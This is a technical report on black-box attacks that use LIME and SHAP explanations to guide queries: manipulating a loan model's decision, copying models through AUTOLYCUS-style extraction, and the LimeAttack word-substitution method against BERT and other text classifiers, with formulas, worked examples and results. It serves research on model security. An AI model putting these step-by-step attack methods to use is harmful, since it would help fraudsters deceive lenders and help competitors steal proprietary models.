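# Query-based attacks on black-box models that exploit local explanations

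## Black-box access, local explanations and the two kinds of attack

In a query-based attack on a black-box model, the attacker can send inputs to a machine-learning model and read its answers, but cannot see its parameters, code or training data. Some attackers also have a local explanation, which is an account of why the model gave its answer for one particular input. A common form is the feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a field on a form, a word in a text, a pixel in an image) a number for its influence on that answer. Developers use these numbers for debugging, and customers and regulators ask for them for the sake of accountability. They also help attackers, because a feature that strongly influenced the last answer is a promising one to change in the next input.

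A lender might put a credit model behind a web interface. An applicant fills in twenty fields, including income, existing debt, the age of the bank account and the sum requested. The interface returns a decision and the fields that counted most towards it, such as a refusal based mainly on existing debt and account age. This example is invented, but cloud providers use similar ones. Microsoft's documentation for Azure Machine Learning gives the approval or refusal of a customer's loan as an example of what a local explanation should account for. AWS's *Credit risk prediction and explainability with Amazon SageMaker* is a worked example that trains a model on German credit data and computes attributions for its predictions.

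An honest applicant can use the ranking to decide what to change. Paying off some debt before applying again is more likely to help than asking for a slightly smaller loan. But according to Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression*, an attribution shows only that the model uses a feature, not whether the feature has any real relationship to the outcome. The ranking also applies only to her application, and it does not show how low her debt would have to be.

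An attacker can use the same reply to manipulate the decision or to copy the model. To get a loan they should not have, they can leave eighteen fields alone and enter smaller debts or an older account until the decision changes, without any change in their actual finances. To copy the model, they can use the ranking to find fields where a change is likely to reveal a threshold, and train the copy on the replies, each of which is a labelled example. *A View on Vulnerabilites* (Pachl, Langer and colleagues), a survey of the literature up to March 2024, illustrates model theft with a competitor who replicates a proprietary credit-scoring model.

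### Access and query budget

The lender's model is the target model, which the attacker can query but not inspect. The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker may send to it, whether the limit comes from a price per request, a rate limit or the risk of detection. An attacker with score access receives class probabilities or confidence values for each query, while one with hard-label access receives only the predicted class. Suppose the attacker lowers the stated debt a little and the probability of approval rises from 0.38 to 0.41, but the loan is still refused. With score access, they know that the change helped. With hard-label access, they see "refused" both times and cannot tell whether the change was too small or in the wrong direction.

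The term "black-box" therefore describes very little on its own. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations against the privacy of data or the confidentiality of models. They point out that researchers call a service black-box whether it returns only a class, adds a counterfactual explanation (a nearby input that would have received a different answer), or even returns the full gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each feature). They propose describing an attack setting by six items instead: the attacker's goal, their knowledge of the model, the prediction output, how they obtain explanations, their auxiliary data, and the query budget.

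An earlier attack by the same three researchers shows why the longer description is useful. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) gives the attacker a hard label and an explanation for each query. The explanation comes from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, or from SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. The attacker also knows the type of the target model (such as a decision tree), the names of the classes and the permitted range of every feature, and normally starts with a few sample inputs.

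### Evasion, extraction and their measures

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that the target model misclassifies it. If f(x) is the class that the model assigns to an input x, the attacker starts from an x with an unwelcome f(x) and looks for a nearby x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x) but the same correct class. Researchers judge such attacks by their success rate (the share of starting inputs for which the attacker finds such an x′ within the budget), the size of the change and the number of queries. The size may be the number of altered fields, words or pixels, or a distance between x and x′. These measures have to be read together, because an attacker who may change all twenty fields of a loan application will nearly always succeed, and one with millions of queries needs little guidance to find x′.

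In an extraction attack, the attacker trains or reconstructs a copy of the target model from its answers. The usual measure is agreement, the share of test inputs on which the copy g and the target model f give the same class:

agreement = (1/n) · Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

where the sum runs over n test inputs and each term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is a different matter, since a copy can be right as often as the target model and still make different mistakes. Agreement also depends on the choice of test inputs. Ordinary test data may never reach some branches of a decision tree, and for claims of complete recovery Oksuz and colleagues prefer tests that also sample points evenly from the whole input space.

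An attack's agreement figure should be read together with its query count. On Adult Income, a set of census records with 14 features, the AUTOLYCUS attack of Oksuz and colleagues copied a decision tree with 93.7% agreement after 1,000 queries. An older attack, path-finding, reached 100% but needed 18,323 queries. The less exact copy may be enough for a competitor who wants to undercut the lender, but it would not be enough for someone who wants to know exactly where a threshold lies.

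Neither result shows how much the explanation contributed. For that, the comparison has to be with the same attacker minus the explanation, which Oksuz and colleagues write as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here M is the measure of success, A the attack, o the prediction output, e the explanation, K the auxiliary knowledge and Q the query budget. Many studies do not hold the other terms fixed when they add e. The review's clearest example is an attack by Liu and colleagues that infers whether a record was in the training data. The attack combined explanations with a new procedure that queries the model many times per record, and a variant of the procedure without explanations also improved substantially on older attacks.

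### The cost of searching blind

Without an explanation, the attacker has to find out by trial which features matter, and the number of trials grows quickly when several features must change together. Suppose the loan is approved only if three particular fields out of twenty change together. There are 1,140 ways to choose three fields, so trying five new values for each field takes up to 1,140 × 5³ = 142,500 inputs. If an explanation ranks the right three fields among its top five, the attacker can skip the other fifteen, which the model hardly uses. That leaves 10 choices and 1,250 inputs, a reduction by a factor of 114.

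With hard-label access, the blind search is about as hard as this arithmetic suggests, because every failed input returns the same label. Score access makes the search easier. The attacker can change one field at a time, record how far the score moves, and produce their own ranking of the fields after 21 queries, including one for the original application. The same method takes far more queries for images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so changing each value once would take 150,529 queries, including one for the original image.

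Extraction also depends on the number of features. Oksuz and colleagues cite a result by Milli and colleagues for a two-layer neural network with d input features and h hidden units. The information an attacker needs from labels grows at least in proportion to d × h. If the service returns gradients, on the order of h log h queries are enough under the proof's assumptions, regardless of d.

Exhaustive search is a weak baseline, however, because a competent attacker without explanations can test groups of features together, or try random directions and keep whatever helps. A ranking can also mislead. If one of the three necessary fields matters only in combination with the others, a method that scores fields one at a time may rank it near the bottom, and a search among the top five will then fail. The factor of 114 assumes a good ranking and a naive attacker, so any real advantage will be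 smaller.

### Where the explanation comes from

An attacker can get a local explanation from the service, compute one from ordinary queries, or compute one on a substitute model. Only an explanation from the service can reveal information that ordinary queries do not.

The large cloud providers all offer explanations in some form, but not all to the same audience. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, a customer who requests an explanation gets the prediction and an attribution score for each feature. Amazon's equivalent is SageMaker Clarify. AWS's *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify* describes an endpoint where the explainer calls the model for predictions, computes the attributions and returns both. A setting in the caller's request can override the endpoint's own setting, according to AWS's *Invoke the endpoint*. In an AWS example, the caller requests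 attributions only for scores above 0.8, and the reply contains a score of 0.638 and an empty explanation field.

In IBM's Watson OpenScale, sold separately or as part of the watsonx.governance service, the operator chooses LIME or SHAP for local explanations and sets how many altered inputs are used to compute each one, according to IBM's *Configuring explainability*. Microsoft describes a dashboard for data scientists, which is harder for an attacker to reach. For tabular data, the dashboard's attributions come from a tree-based model that imitates the customer's model, so they are only as accurate as the imitation.

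The explainers on these platforms do not automatically show attributions to outsiders. Oksuz and colleagues observe that most of them serve model developers and use the model's internals. The lender decides whether a loan applicant sees any of the explanation.

If the lender passes on no explanations, the attacker can still run LIME against the ordinary interface, because the method needs only inputs and outputs. The obstacle is the number of queries. IBM's *Explaining transactions*, a page for an older release, gives 5,000 as the usual number of altered inputs for one LIME explanation, five times the total query budget with which AUTOLYCUS copied the Adult Income tree. An attacker can use fewer queries and accept a rougher ranking. In either case, LIME calculates the explanation from answers the attacker already has, so it may arrange them more usefully but adds no information about the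 target model.

An attacker with a substitute model can compute explanations without querying the target model. They train the substitute on similar data, or on answers already collected from the target, and can then compute as many attributions on it as they like, including gradients. These attributions describe the substitute, so they are a good guide to the target only to the extent that both models rely on the same features. Any information they contain about the target came from the data and answers used to train the substitute.

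An explanation from the service may draw on material that the caller never sees, such as the scores behind a hard label, the gradients, or a background set of records against which the explainer measures each feature's influence. Sometimes the explainer uses none of these, and a caller with score access could then reproduce a LIME explanation by sending enough queries. The service's explanation still saves the caller queries, because one request triggers thousands of model evaluations but counts only once against the query budget. For this reason, Oksuz and colleagues do not treat "one query" as a consistent unit, and they ask researchers to report external requests and, where possible, internal evaluations of the target model.

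Their own classification has five acquisition paths. "Target-released" explanations are those that the service returns. "Attacker-derived" explanations are those that attackers compute themselves, either from ordinary queries or from a substitute model. The others are secondary disclosure (a leaked or shared report about somebody else), privileged access (explanations available only to a developer or model owner) and released global artifacts, such as a published simplified version of the whole model. These three depend on something other than querying the target model and matter less for the attacks discussed here. A lender that switches off its explanations closes the target-released path but leaves the attacker-derived one open. In an extraction study by Yan and colleagues, which the review covers, attacker-derived explanations preserved part of the advantage.

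### What the explanation does for the attacker

Oksuz and colleagues distinguish six roles that an explanation can play in an attack. As a *gradient oracle*, it supplies derivatives from which the attacker can work out the model's parameters. For a linear model with output w · x + b, the gradient is the weight vector w, so one query reveals every weight. Larger models require more queries, but gradients still help a lot. In experiments by Milli and colleagues, a copy of a network for handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. In *boundary localization*, counterfactual explanations show the attacker a point just across the boundary between two classes. In *surrogate supervision*, the attacker trains a copy of the target model, which the review calls a "surrogate", to reproduce the target's explanations as well as its answers. Yan and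 colleagues gained 1.25 percentage points of accuracy this way on handwritten digits and 9.25 on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs.

Explanations play two of the roles in attacks on personal data. An explanation is a *membership statistic* when its values tend to differ between records in the training data and records outside it. It is an *inverse representation* when the attacker can use it to recover the private input it describes.

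The rest of this report mainly concerns the remaining role, *query guidance*, in which the attacker uses the explanation only to choose the next query. AUTOLYCUS uses LIME or SHAP to decide which features to alter in the next query, but trains the copy only on the inputs and the labels returned for them. An error in the explanation can therefore waste queries or leave a region unexplored, but it cannot put a false label into the copy's training data.

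The review does not cover ordinary evasion attacks, but they combine explanations and queries in the same way. The attacker uses the explanation's ranking to choose which field, word or pixel to change, then checks the target model's output to see whether the change worked. Pachl and colleagues report that attackers who change only the pixels or features that an explanation marks as important keep a high success rate while altering fewer pixels, and that some of them do this without any knowledge of the target model's internals. Explanations can also be too fine-grained to help. When Oksuz and colleagues tried AUTOLYCUS on images, LIME and SHAP scores for single pixels carried too little information to guide the search.

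## How LIME and SHAP turn model outputs into feature scores

LIME and SHAP both compare the target model's outputs on many altered versions of one input, and give a feature a high score if changing it tends to change the output. They differ in how they alter the input, how much weight they give each altered version, and what they return. These differences matter to an attacker because a score that shows which feature to change may not show what to change it to.

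### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME for models that are too complex to explain as a whole. Even if no simple formula fits such a model everywhere, a linear one may fit well enough around a single input x. LIME finds it in five steps:

1. Make N altered copies of x by removing or changing some of its parts. For each copy z, write down a vector z′ with a 1 for every part that is still in its original state and a 0 for every part that is not.
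2. Query the target model on each copy and record the output f(z), usually the probability of one class.
3. Give each copy a weight π(z), which is larger the closer the copy is to x.
4. Fit a linear model g that predicts the outputs from the ones and zeros, using only a few of the parts.
5. Read off the coefficients of g, which are the scores.

The fourth step chooses the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

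where the sum runs over the N copies. The squared term is the gap between the target model's output and the local linear model's prediction, and the weight π(z) makes a gap near x cost more than one far away. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if g uses at most K parts and to infinity otherwise, so that the explanation stays short enough to read. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so they select K with the lasso, a regression method that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares.

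The weight comes from an exponential kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance suited to the data, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls. A copy at distance σ from x has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.02.

The current LIME package differs slightly from the paper. According to its documentation, it fits the linear model by ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients slightly. For text and tables, it reports at most ten features by default, so an explanation of a loan application with twenty fields would leave out at least half of them.

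Ribeiro and colleagues allow the output f(z) to be either a probability or a binary indicator, which is 1 if the model chose the class and 0 if it did not. An attacker with hard-label access can therefore run LIME too, although each answer carries less information than a probability would.

### Text, images and tables

For text, LIME treats words as the parts of the input. By default, the LIME package deletes every occurrence of the chosen words. If word order matters to the model, the user can set the package to treat each position as a separate part and replace removed words with a placeholder. In both cases, the score describes the effect of removing a word, so it doesn't measure what happens when an attacker replaces "excellent" with "decent".

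For images, LIME divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and hides some of them by turning them grey. Each score applies to a whole patch and does not show which of its pixels to alter or how. This method cannot explain some model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which the presence or absence of a patch cannot explain because the tone is everywhere.

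Tabular data needs a different approach because there is no obvious way to remove a feature such as income. The default method sorts each continuous feature into four bins. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bin edges lie at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the background data, a set of records supplied by whoever sets up the explainer. Each coefficient therefore applies to a feature within an interval, such as "debt between 15,000 and 22,000", rather than to debt in general.

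*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the software makes the altered copies. For each continuous feature, it picks one of the four bins with equal probability and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin edges. The curve has the same mean and spread as the background data in that bin. The entry in z′ is 1 if the new value falls in the same bin as the original, and 0 otherwise. For categorical features, such as the purpose of a loan, the entry is 1 if the category is the same.

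Distance works differently as well. If m is the number of features that have left their original bins, the weight is

π(z) = exp(−m / 2ν²)

where ν is the kernel width. The documentation gives the default as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. (Garreau and von Luxburg put the 0.75 inside the square root, which makes the kernel slightly wider.) With the documented width, a copy in which every feature has changed bins still has a weight of 0.41, however many features there are. Such an explanation is local only in a weak sense. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) makes a similar point: binning before sampling produces copies that resemble a global neighbourhood more than a local one, and the weights then have to counteract this. At the default width they do so only mildly.

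The bins also make the explanation insensitive to small changes within a bin. Two loan applications whose values fall in the same bins get the same coefficients, apart from random variation in the copies. But a slight shift in one value across a bin edge can change the explanation completely, even if the target model's output hardly moves.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the lender's model uses only two fields, debt and account age. An applicant with a debt of 18,000 and an 8-month-old account has a refusal probability of 0.80. Her debt falls in the bin from 15,000 to 22,000, and her account age falls in the lowest bin, which ends at 12 months. LIME would normally use thousands of altered copies, but the original and three altered copies are enough to show the calculation. With two features, the default kernel gives a copy with m changed bins a weight of exp(−m / 2.25).

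| Debt | Account age | Debt in original bin | Age in original bin | Refusal probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 8 months | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 9,000 | 8 months | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 18,000 | 30 months | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 9,000 | 30 months | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

Because each combination of ones and zeros appears once, there is a short way to solve the least-squares problem. Moving debt out of its bin lowers the refusal probability by 0.40 if the account is new and by 0.50 if it is old. The coefficient is the average of these two differences, with the second weighted at 0.64:

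(0.40 + 0.64 × 0.50) / 1.64 = 0.44

The same calculation for account age uses differences of 0.10 and 0.20, and gives 0.14. With the constant term, the local linear model is

g = 0.24 + 0.44 · (debt in original bin) + 0.14 · (age in original bin)

For the original application it predicts 0.82, close to the true 0.80. The calculation leaves out the ridge penalty, which would matter with four inputs. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the penalty makes virtually no difference with the usual 5,000.

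Now suppose the lender returns only "refused" or "approved" and refuses whenever the probability is above 0.5. The four outputs become 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the coefficients become 1.00 for debt and 0 for account age. The attacker still learns that debt matters most, but not that an older account helps, because the change in age never moves the probability across 0.5 in these four inputs. More copies could reveal the effect of age if some are close enough to the boundary for age to change the decision.

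The example also makes the attacker's task look easier than it is, because both altered debts are lower than the original. In a full run, the copies outside her bin would include higher debts too. Garreau and von Luxburg derive a formula for the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows. For a very wide kernel, each coefficient is the average output inside the bin minus the average output outside it. If the average refusal probabilities in the four debt bins, from lowest to highest, were 0.20, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90, the coefficient for the third bin would be 0.70 − (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.23. The coefficient is positive because leaving the bin makes refusal less likely on average, but moving up to the fourth bin would make it more likely.

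### Shapley values and SHAP

The game-theory rule behind SHAP is the Shapley value, which divides a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

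F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change from adding feature i. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The score is therefore the average contribution of feature i over all orderings.

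The loan example already contains the numbers for two features. Take the application with a debt of 9,000 and a 30-month-old account as the reference, and let any unknown feature have its reference value. Then v is 0.20 with neither feature known, 0.70 with only debt, 0.40 with only account age and 0.80 with both. There are two possible orders, so each difference counts for half:

φ(debt) = ½ · (0.70 − 0.20) + ½ · (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.45

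φ(age) = ½ · (0.40 − 0.20) + ½ · (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.15

The two scores add up to 0.60, the difference between the applicant's 0.80 and the reference's 0.20. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only Shapley values have this property and two others: a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee all three, which is why its prediction for the original application was slightly off.

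The result depends on the reference, and in practice SHAP usually averages over many background records rather than using one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two ways of doing this. One fills in the unknown features from the reference data regardless of the known ones, and the other averages only over cases that match the known ones. The two methods agree only if the features are independent of each other. An applicant's income and debt are rarely independent, so two correct SHAP implementations can give the same applicant different scores.

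Kernel SHAP, the version for black-box models, estimates these scores with a regression much like LIME's. A copy that keeps k of the M original features gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. With twenty features, a copy that keeps one feature or nineteen has a weight of 0.05, while one that keeps ten has a weight of about 0.000001. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features change, but Kernel SHAP gives most weight to the copies at both extremes. For the copies that keep all features or none, the weight is infinite, which forces the scores to add up exactly.

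SHAP returns a base value, which is the model's expected output when no features are known, and one signed amount per feature. Kernel SHAP does not sort values into bins, so its output contains no intervals or thresholds.

### Rank, sign, size and candidate value

An attacker can rank features by the absolute size of their LIME or SHAP scores and use the ranking to guess which feature to change first. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME gives a feature the model does not use a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. With enough perturbed copies of the input, the bottom of LIME's ranking should therefore contain the features that are safe to ignore.

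The sign of a score shows whether the feature pushed the output towards the class or away from it. An attacker can act on the sign almost directly for text, because deleting a word with a positive score should make the class less likely. The sign is much harder to use for tabular data. For example, a positive score for debt does not show whether to raise or lower the debt, so the attacker has to work that out from common sense or another query.

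A score's size shows how much the feature contributed compared with the alternatives that the method tried. It can sometimes stand in for the gradient. Vora and Samala (2022), in *Scoring Black-Box Models for Adversarial Robustness*, use LIME's weights this way for image classifiers that they treat as black boxes. For tabular data, however, binning removes the obvious link between LIME's coefficients and the gradient, according to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020). SHAP scores can also differ from the gradient, but for another reason. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the score is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the average. If each extra 1,000 of debt adds 0.03 to the refusal score and an applicant's debt is average, debt gets a SHAP score of zero, even though paying off 10,000 would lower her refusal score by 0.30.

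Among the explanations described here, only LIME's default for tables supplies candidate values, which are specific numbers to put into the next query. These are the bin edges. In an example from Oksuz and colleagues' AUTOLYCUS attack, a model recommends crops from soil and weather data. The original sample has a humidity of 91.71, and the attacker queries the model with 88.49, which is 0.01 below the lower end of LIME's interval. SHAP gives no interval, so the attacker has to choose how far to move each value. In the same example, the attacker moves humidity by 10 in either direction and raises potassium from 9 to 19.

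Oksuz and colleagues call the edges of LIME's bins "decision boundaries". This name is misleading with the default settings, because the edges are percentiles of the background data and would be the same for any target model. The lender's model might start approving loans at a debt of 12,000, while the nearest bin edge is at 15,000. A bin edge can still be a useful place to query, as Magara and colleagues found for continuous features.

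### What a self-computed explanation costs

An attacker who computes the explanation must query the model once for each altered copy. According to its documentation, LIME uses 5,000 samples by default for text and tables, and 1,000 for images. If the attacker can see the model's scores, one set of samples is enough to explain every class, because each reply contains all the probabilities. The model's owner can run this many samples quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in less than three seconds on a laptop. An outsider limited to one query per second would need about 83 minutes to send the same number of queries.

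The number of queries rises quickly if the attacker wants a new explanation after every change. Ten explanations take 50,000 queries for text and 10,000 for images. Each text or image explanation uses altered copies of one input, so the model's outputs for those copies help little in explaining a very different input.

Tables are an exception because, under the default settings, the software draws the altered values from the bins in the same way for every input. The attacker can therefore keep the 5,000 answers and explain any other application without new queries, recalculating only the ones, zeros and weights. This does not work with an optional setting that draws the values around the input. For an extraction attack, however, 5,000 answers are already a sizeable training set, and the attacker may do better to train the copy on them directly.

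An attacker who has score access and only wants to rank the features may be able to do so by changing one field at a time. In the loan example, this takes three queries, including the original, and gives differences of 0.40 for debt and 0.10 for account age, the same order as LIME and SHAP. LIME and SHAP change several features at once, so they can also detect features that matter only in combination.

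Computing exact Shapley values takes more queries than most query budgets allow. Twenty features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, each of which needs at least one query. Kernel SHAP evaluates only a sample of the subsets, but if it averages over background records, it needs one query per record for each subset. With 100 background records, 50 subsets require 5,000 queries.

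## Choosing which words to replace when only the label is visible

An attacker who wants a text classifier to misjudge a film review usually replaces a few words with synonyms, so that a human reader would still see the same opinion. A review of 18 words with 50 possible synonyms for each has 900 versions that differ from the original in one word, and far more that differ in two. An attacker with a small query budget cannot try them all, so they must first find out which words the target model relies on.

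### Deleting one word at a time

With score access, the attacker can delete one word, send the shortened text and see how far the model's confidence falls. The importance of the word xᵢ in a text X is

I(xᵢ) = F(X) − F(X without xᵢ)

where F is the model's confidence in the original class. Suppose a model gives "a clever and moving film" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the probability falls to 0.80 without "clever", 0.70 without "moving" and 0.94 without "film", the attacker tries synonyms for "moving" first. Ranking a text of n words this way takes n + 1 queries. Score access can make an attack very cheap overall. *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (2025) describes one that reuses word substitutions collected from earlier data. It needs 27.49 queries on average and succeeds 99.70% of the time.

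With hard-label access, the same deletions reveal almost nothing about which words matter. The model labels all three shortened versions of the example "positive", so every word gets an importance of zero. A word gets a nonzero importance only if deleting it alone changes the label, which is rare when several words in a text support the same label.

Earlier hard-label attacks therefore start without a ranking. They replace random words with synonyms until the label changes, then bring the text back towards the original while keeping the wrong label. HLBB does this with a genetic algorithm, while TextHoaxer and LeapAttack search a space of word vectors. TextHacker, by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), learns which words matter from the label changes its own substitutions cause. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) object in *LimeAttack* that such attacks use many queries to bring the text back towards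 the original and depend heavily on the random start.

### How LimeAttack works

LimeAttack starts from the original text and moves outwards, changing the words that LIME ranks highest:

1. For a text of n words, make n copies and hide a random selection of words in each behind a mask placeholder.
2. Query the target model on each copy, and record 1 if it returns the original label and 0 if it does not.
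3. Fit LIME's weighted linear model to these ones and zeros, with one coefficient per word.
4. Leave out stop words such as "the" and "of", and sort the others by their coefficients.
5. Take the first word on the list, look up its 50 nearest synonyms, and query the model with each of them in place.
6. If the label changes, return the successful version that is most similar to the original. Otherwise, keep some of the altered texts and go on to the next word.

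The synonyms come from word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together. The last two steps form a beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at each step instead of one. An attacker with score access would keep the texts that lowered the model's confidence most. LimeAttack has to choose using only the similarity between each altered text and the original, which it measures with a separate sentence encoder, without querying the target model.

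The texts closest to the original in meaning are not reliably the closest to a change of label, so Zhu and colleagues keep a mixture. With their beam size of 10, they retain the three most similar texts, the three least similar and three random ones. On film reviews classified by BERT, a language model from 2018, this mixture succeeded for 39.3% of texts, compared with 35.8% when keeping only the most similar texts, 31.5% when keeping only the least similar and 32.1% when choosing purely at random.

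### A four-word example

Suppose the target model labels the text "clever, moving holiday film" positive as long as it contains "clever" or "moving". Deleting any single word leaves at least one of those two in place, so all four deletions return "positive" and every word gets an importance of zero.

Random masks can hide both words at once. Four words allow 16 masks, which fall into four groups:

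| "clever" visible | "moving" visible | Number of masks | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 4 | positive |
| yes | no | 4 | positive |
| no | yes | 4 | positive |
| no | no | 4 | negative |

If all 16 masks count equally, the coefficient of a word is the average label with the word visible minus the average with it hidden. With "clever" visible, the label is always positive, and with "clever" hidden, it is positive for half of the masks. Its coefficient is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and "moving" gets the same. The average for "holiday" and "film" is 0.75 either way, so their coefficients are zero. The full fit is

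g = 0.25 + 0.5 · clever + 0.5 · moving + 0 · holiday + 0 · film

Equal weights are a fair approximation of those in LimeAttack. Its kernel has a width of 25 and uses cosine similarity as the distance, which is at most 1 for vectors of ones and zeros. If the code follows the printed formula, every weight lies between 0.998 and 1.

The small number of copies is a bigger problem. For this text, LimeAttack would send only four of the 16 masks. If each word has an even chance of being hidden, there is a 32% chance that none of the four copies hides both "clever" and "moving". All four labels are then the same and give no basis for ranking the words. In an 18-word review with two such words, the chance falls to 0.6%, but it is 9% if three words must all be hidden to change the label. For a text of any length, there are also too few labels to determine the linear model, which has n coefficients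 and a constant for n words but only n labels to fit. Many different models therefore fit equally well, and the result depends on LIME's penalty on complexity.

Even with a perfect fit, the ranking doesn't show how many words the attacker must hide to change the label. Suppose the model labels the text positive only if it contains both "clever" and "moving". The coefficients are again 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the ranking is the same, and only the constant changes, from 0.25 to −0.25. But hiding either word now changes the label, whereas before the attacker had to hide both. *PivotAttack* (2026) makes a related criticism of LimeAttack, that it scores words independently and can miss groups of words that work together.

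### Results with 100 queries

Zhu and colleagues allowed each attack 100 queries per text and counted it as successful only if it changed fewer than 10% of the words. Reviews in MR, their film-review dataset, average 18 words. In a review of that length, the attack can replace only one word, since two would be 11%. Ranking the words takes 18 queries, and the remaining 82 are enough to try all 50 synonyms of the top-ranked word and some of the next word's. The attack therefore depends on a vulnerable word being ranked at or near the top.

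Ranking the words uses more of this budget in longer texts. A 36-word question in the appendix took LimeAttack 39 queries, 36 of which would go to the ranking, while HLBB, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack each needed six. Texts in Yahoo, a set of questions sorted by topic, average 151 words, so one masked copy per word would exceed the budget before the search began. LimeAttack's reported successes on Yahoo must come from shorter texts, fewer copies or a less strict count of queries.

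The experiments covered seven datasets. Four are for classification: the film reviews MR and SST-2, the news set AG, and Yahoo. The other three test whether one sentence follows from another. The target models were BERT and two older kinds of neural network, a CNN and an LSTM. Each attack received the same 1,000 texts, and Zhu and colleagues averaged the results over five runs. These are the success rates on BERT, in per cent:

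| Attack | MR | SST-2 | AG | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 26.6 | 23.0 | 12.7 | 36.3 |
| TextHoaxer | 27.0 | 24.9 | 9.8 | 32.7 |
| LeapAttack | 26.5 | 26.1 | 13.7 | 34.1 |
| TextHacker | 26.5 | 25.4 | 12.9 | 31.3 |
| LimeAttack | 29.2 | 27.8 | 14.6 | 37.4 |

LimeAttack changed 5.9% of the words on MR and 2.9% on AG, about the same share as its rivals. It also had the highest success rates against the CNN and the LSTM, from 17.3% to 49.9%, and on the three sentence-pair datasets, where Zhu and colleagues attacked only BERT.

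But LimeAttack's lead over the runner-up was never large, ranging from 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points across the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The appendix gives p-values for the 12 classification results, and in seven of them the lead is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. LimeAttack's altered texts were also less similar to the originals than those of HLBB, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, which all optimise for similarity.

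Some successful attacks may also have changed the review's meaning. Human judges correctly labeled 81.2% of the original reviews and 76.7% of the altered ones.

### What the ranking contributes

The comparison with other attacks does not isolate LIME, because LimeAttack also searches differently. A better test is to keep the beam search and take the words in random order. Zhu and colleagues did this on BERT with a budget of 1,000 queries:

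| Measure | MR, random order | MR, LIME order | SST-2, random order | SST-2, LIME order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.1% | 39.3% | 32.1% | 36.5% |
| Words changed | 6.1% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Average queries | 157.2 | 153.3 | 148.1 | 132.5 |

LIME mainly helped the attack succeed on more texts within the limit on changed words, adding 9.2 percentage points on MR and 4.4 on SST-2 (the paper's text gives 6 for SST-2, but its table gives 4.4). A wrong first choice can use up that limit, because the search builds on texts it has already altered. LIME hardly reduced the number of queries, since it first has to query the model on the masked copies.

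Random order is a weak baseline, however. TextHacker also ranks words by importance, using only the labels from its own search, and LimeAttack beat it by 2.7 points on MR and 2.4 on SST-2 when both attacked BERT with 100 queries. These margins suggest that LIME adds less than the comparison with random order implies, though they do not measure its value exactly because the two attacks use different search methods.

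If the attacker can see scores, LIME has no advantage over deletion for ranking words. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues tested both rankings in the same score-based attack on MR and got nearly identical success rates on all three models. The LIME version changed slightly more words, 17.4% against 16.3% on BERT. The confidence scores already show the effect of each deletion, so LIME's linear fit adds little information.

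More sophisticated explanations did not help at a budget of 100 queries either. On the CNN with MR, LIME succeeded for 49.9% of texts, SHAP for 49.7% and a decision tree fitted to the masked copies for 50.1%. The differences on BERT with SST-2 were just as small. With 2,000 queries, SHAP and the decision tree beat LIME by 1.6 to 2.2 points. With only 100, the shortage of labels seems to limit the ranking more than the choice of explanation method does.

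Choosing words without the model's scores takes more queries. In a comparison with no query limit, TextFooler, which uses the scores to rank words by deletion, succeeded on 46.5% of MR reviews against BERT with an average of 51 queries. LimeAttack, which sees only the label, succeeded on 47.6% but needed 821 queries. Across all the models and datasets compared, it used 3 to 21 times as many queries as TextFooler for broadly similar success rates.

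### Language models and later comparisons

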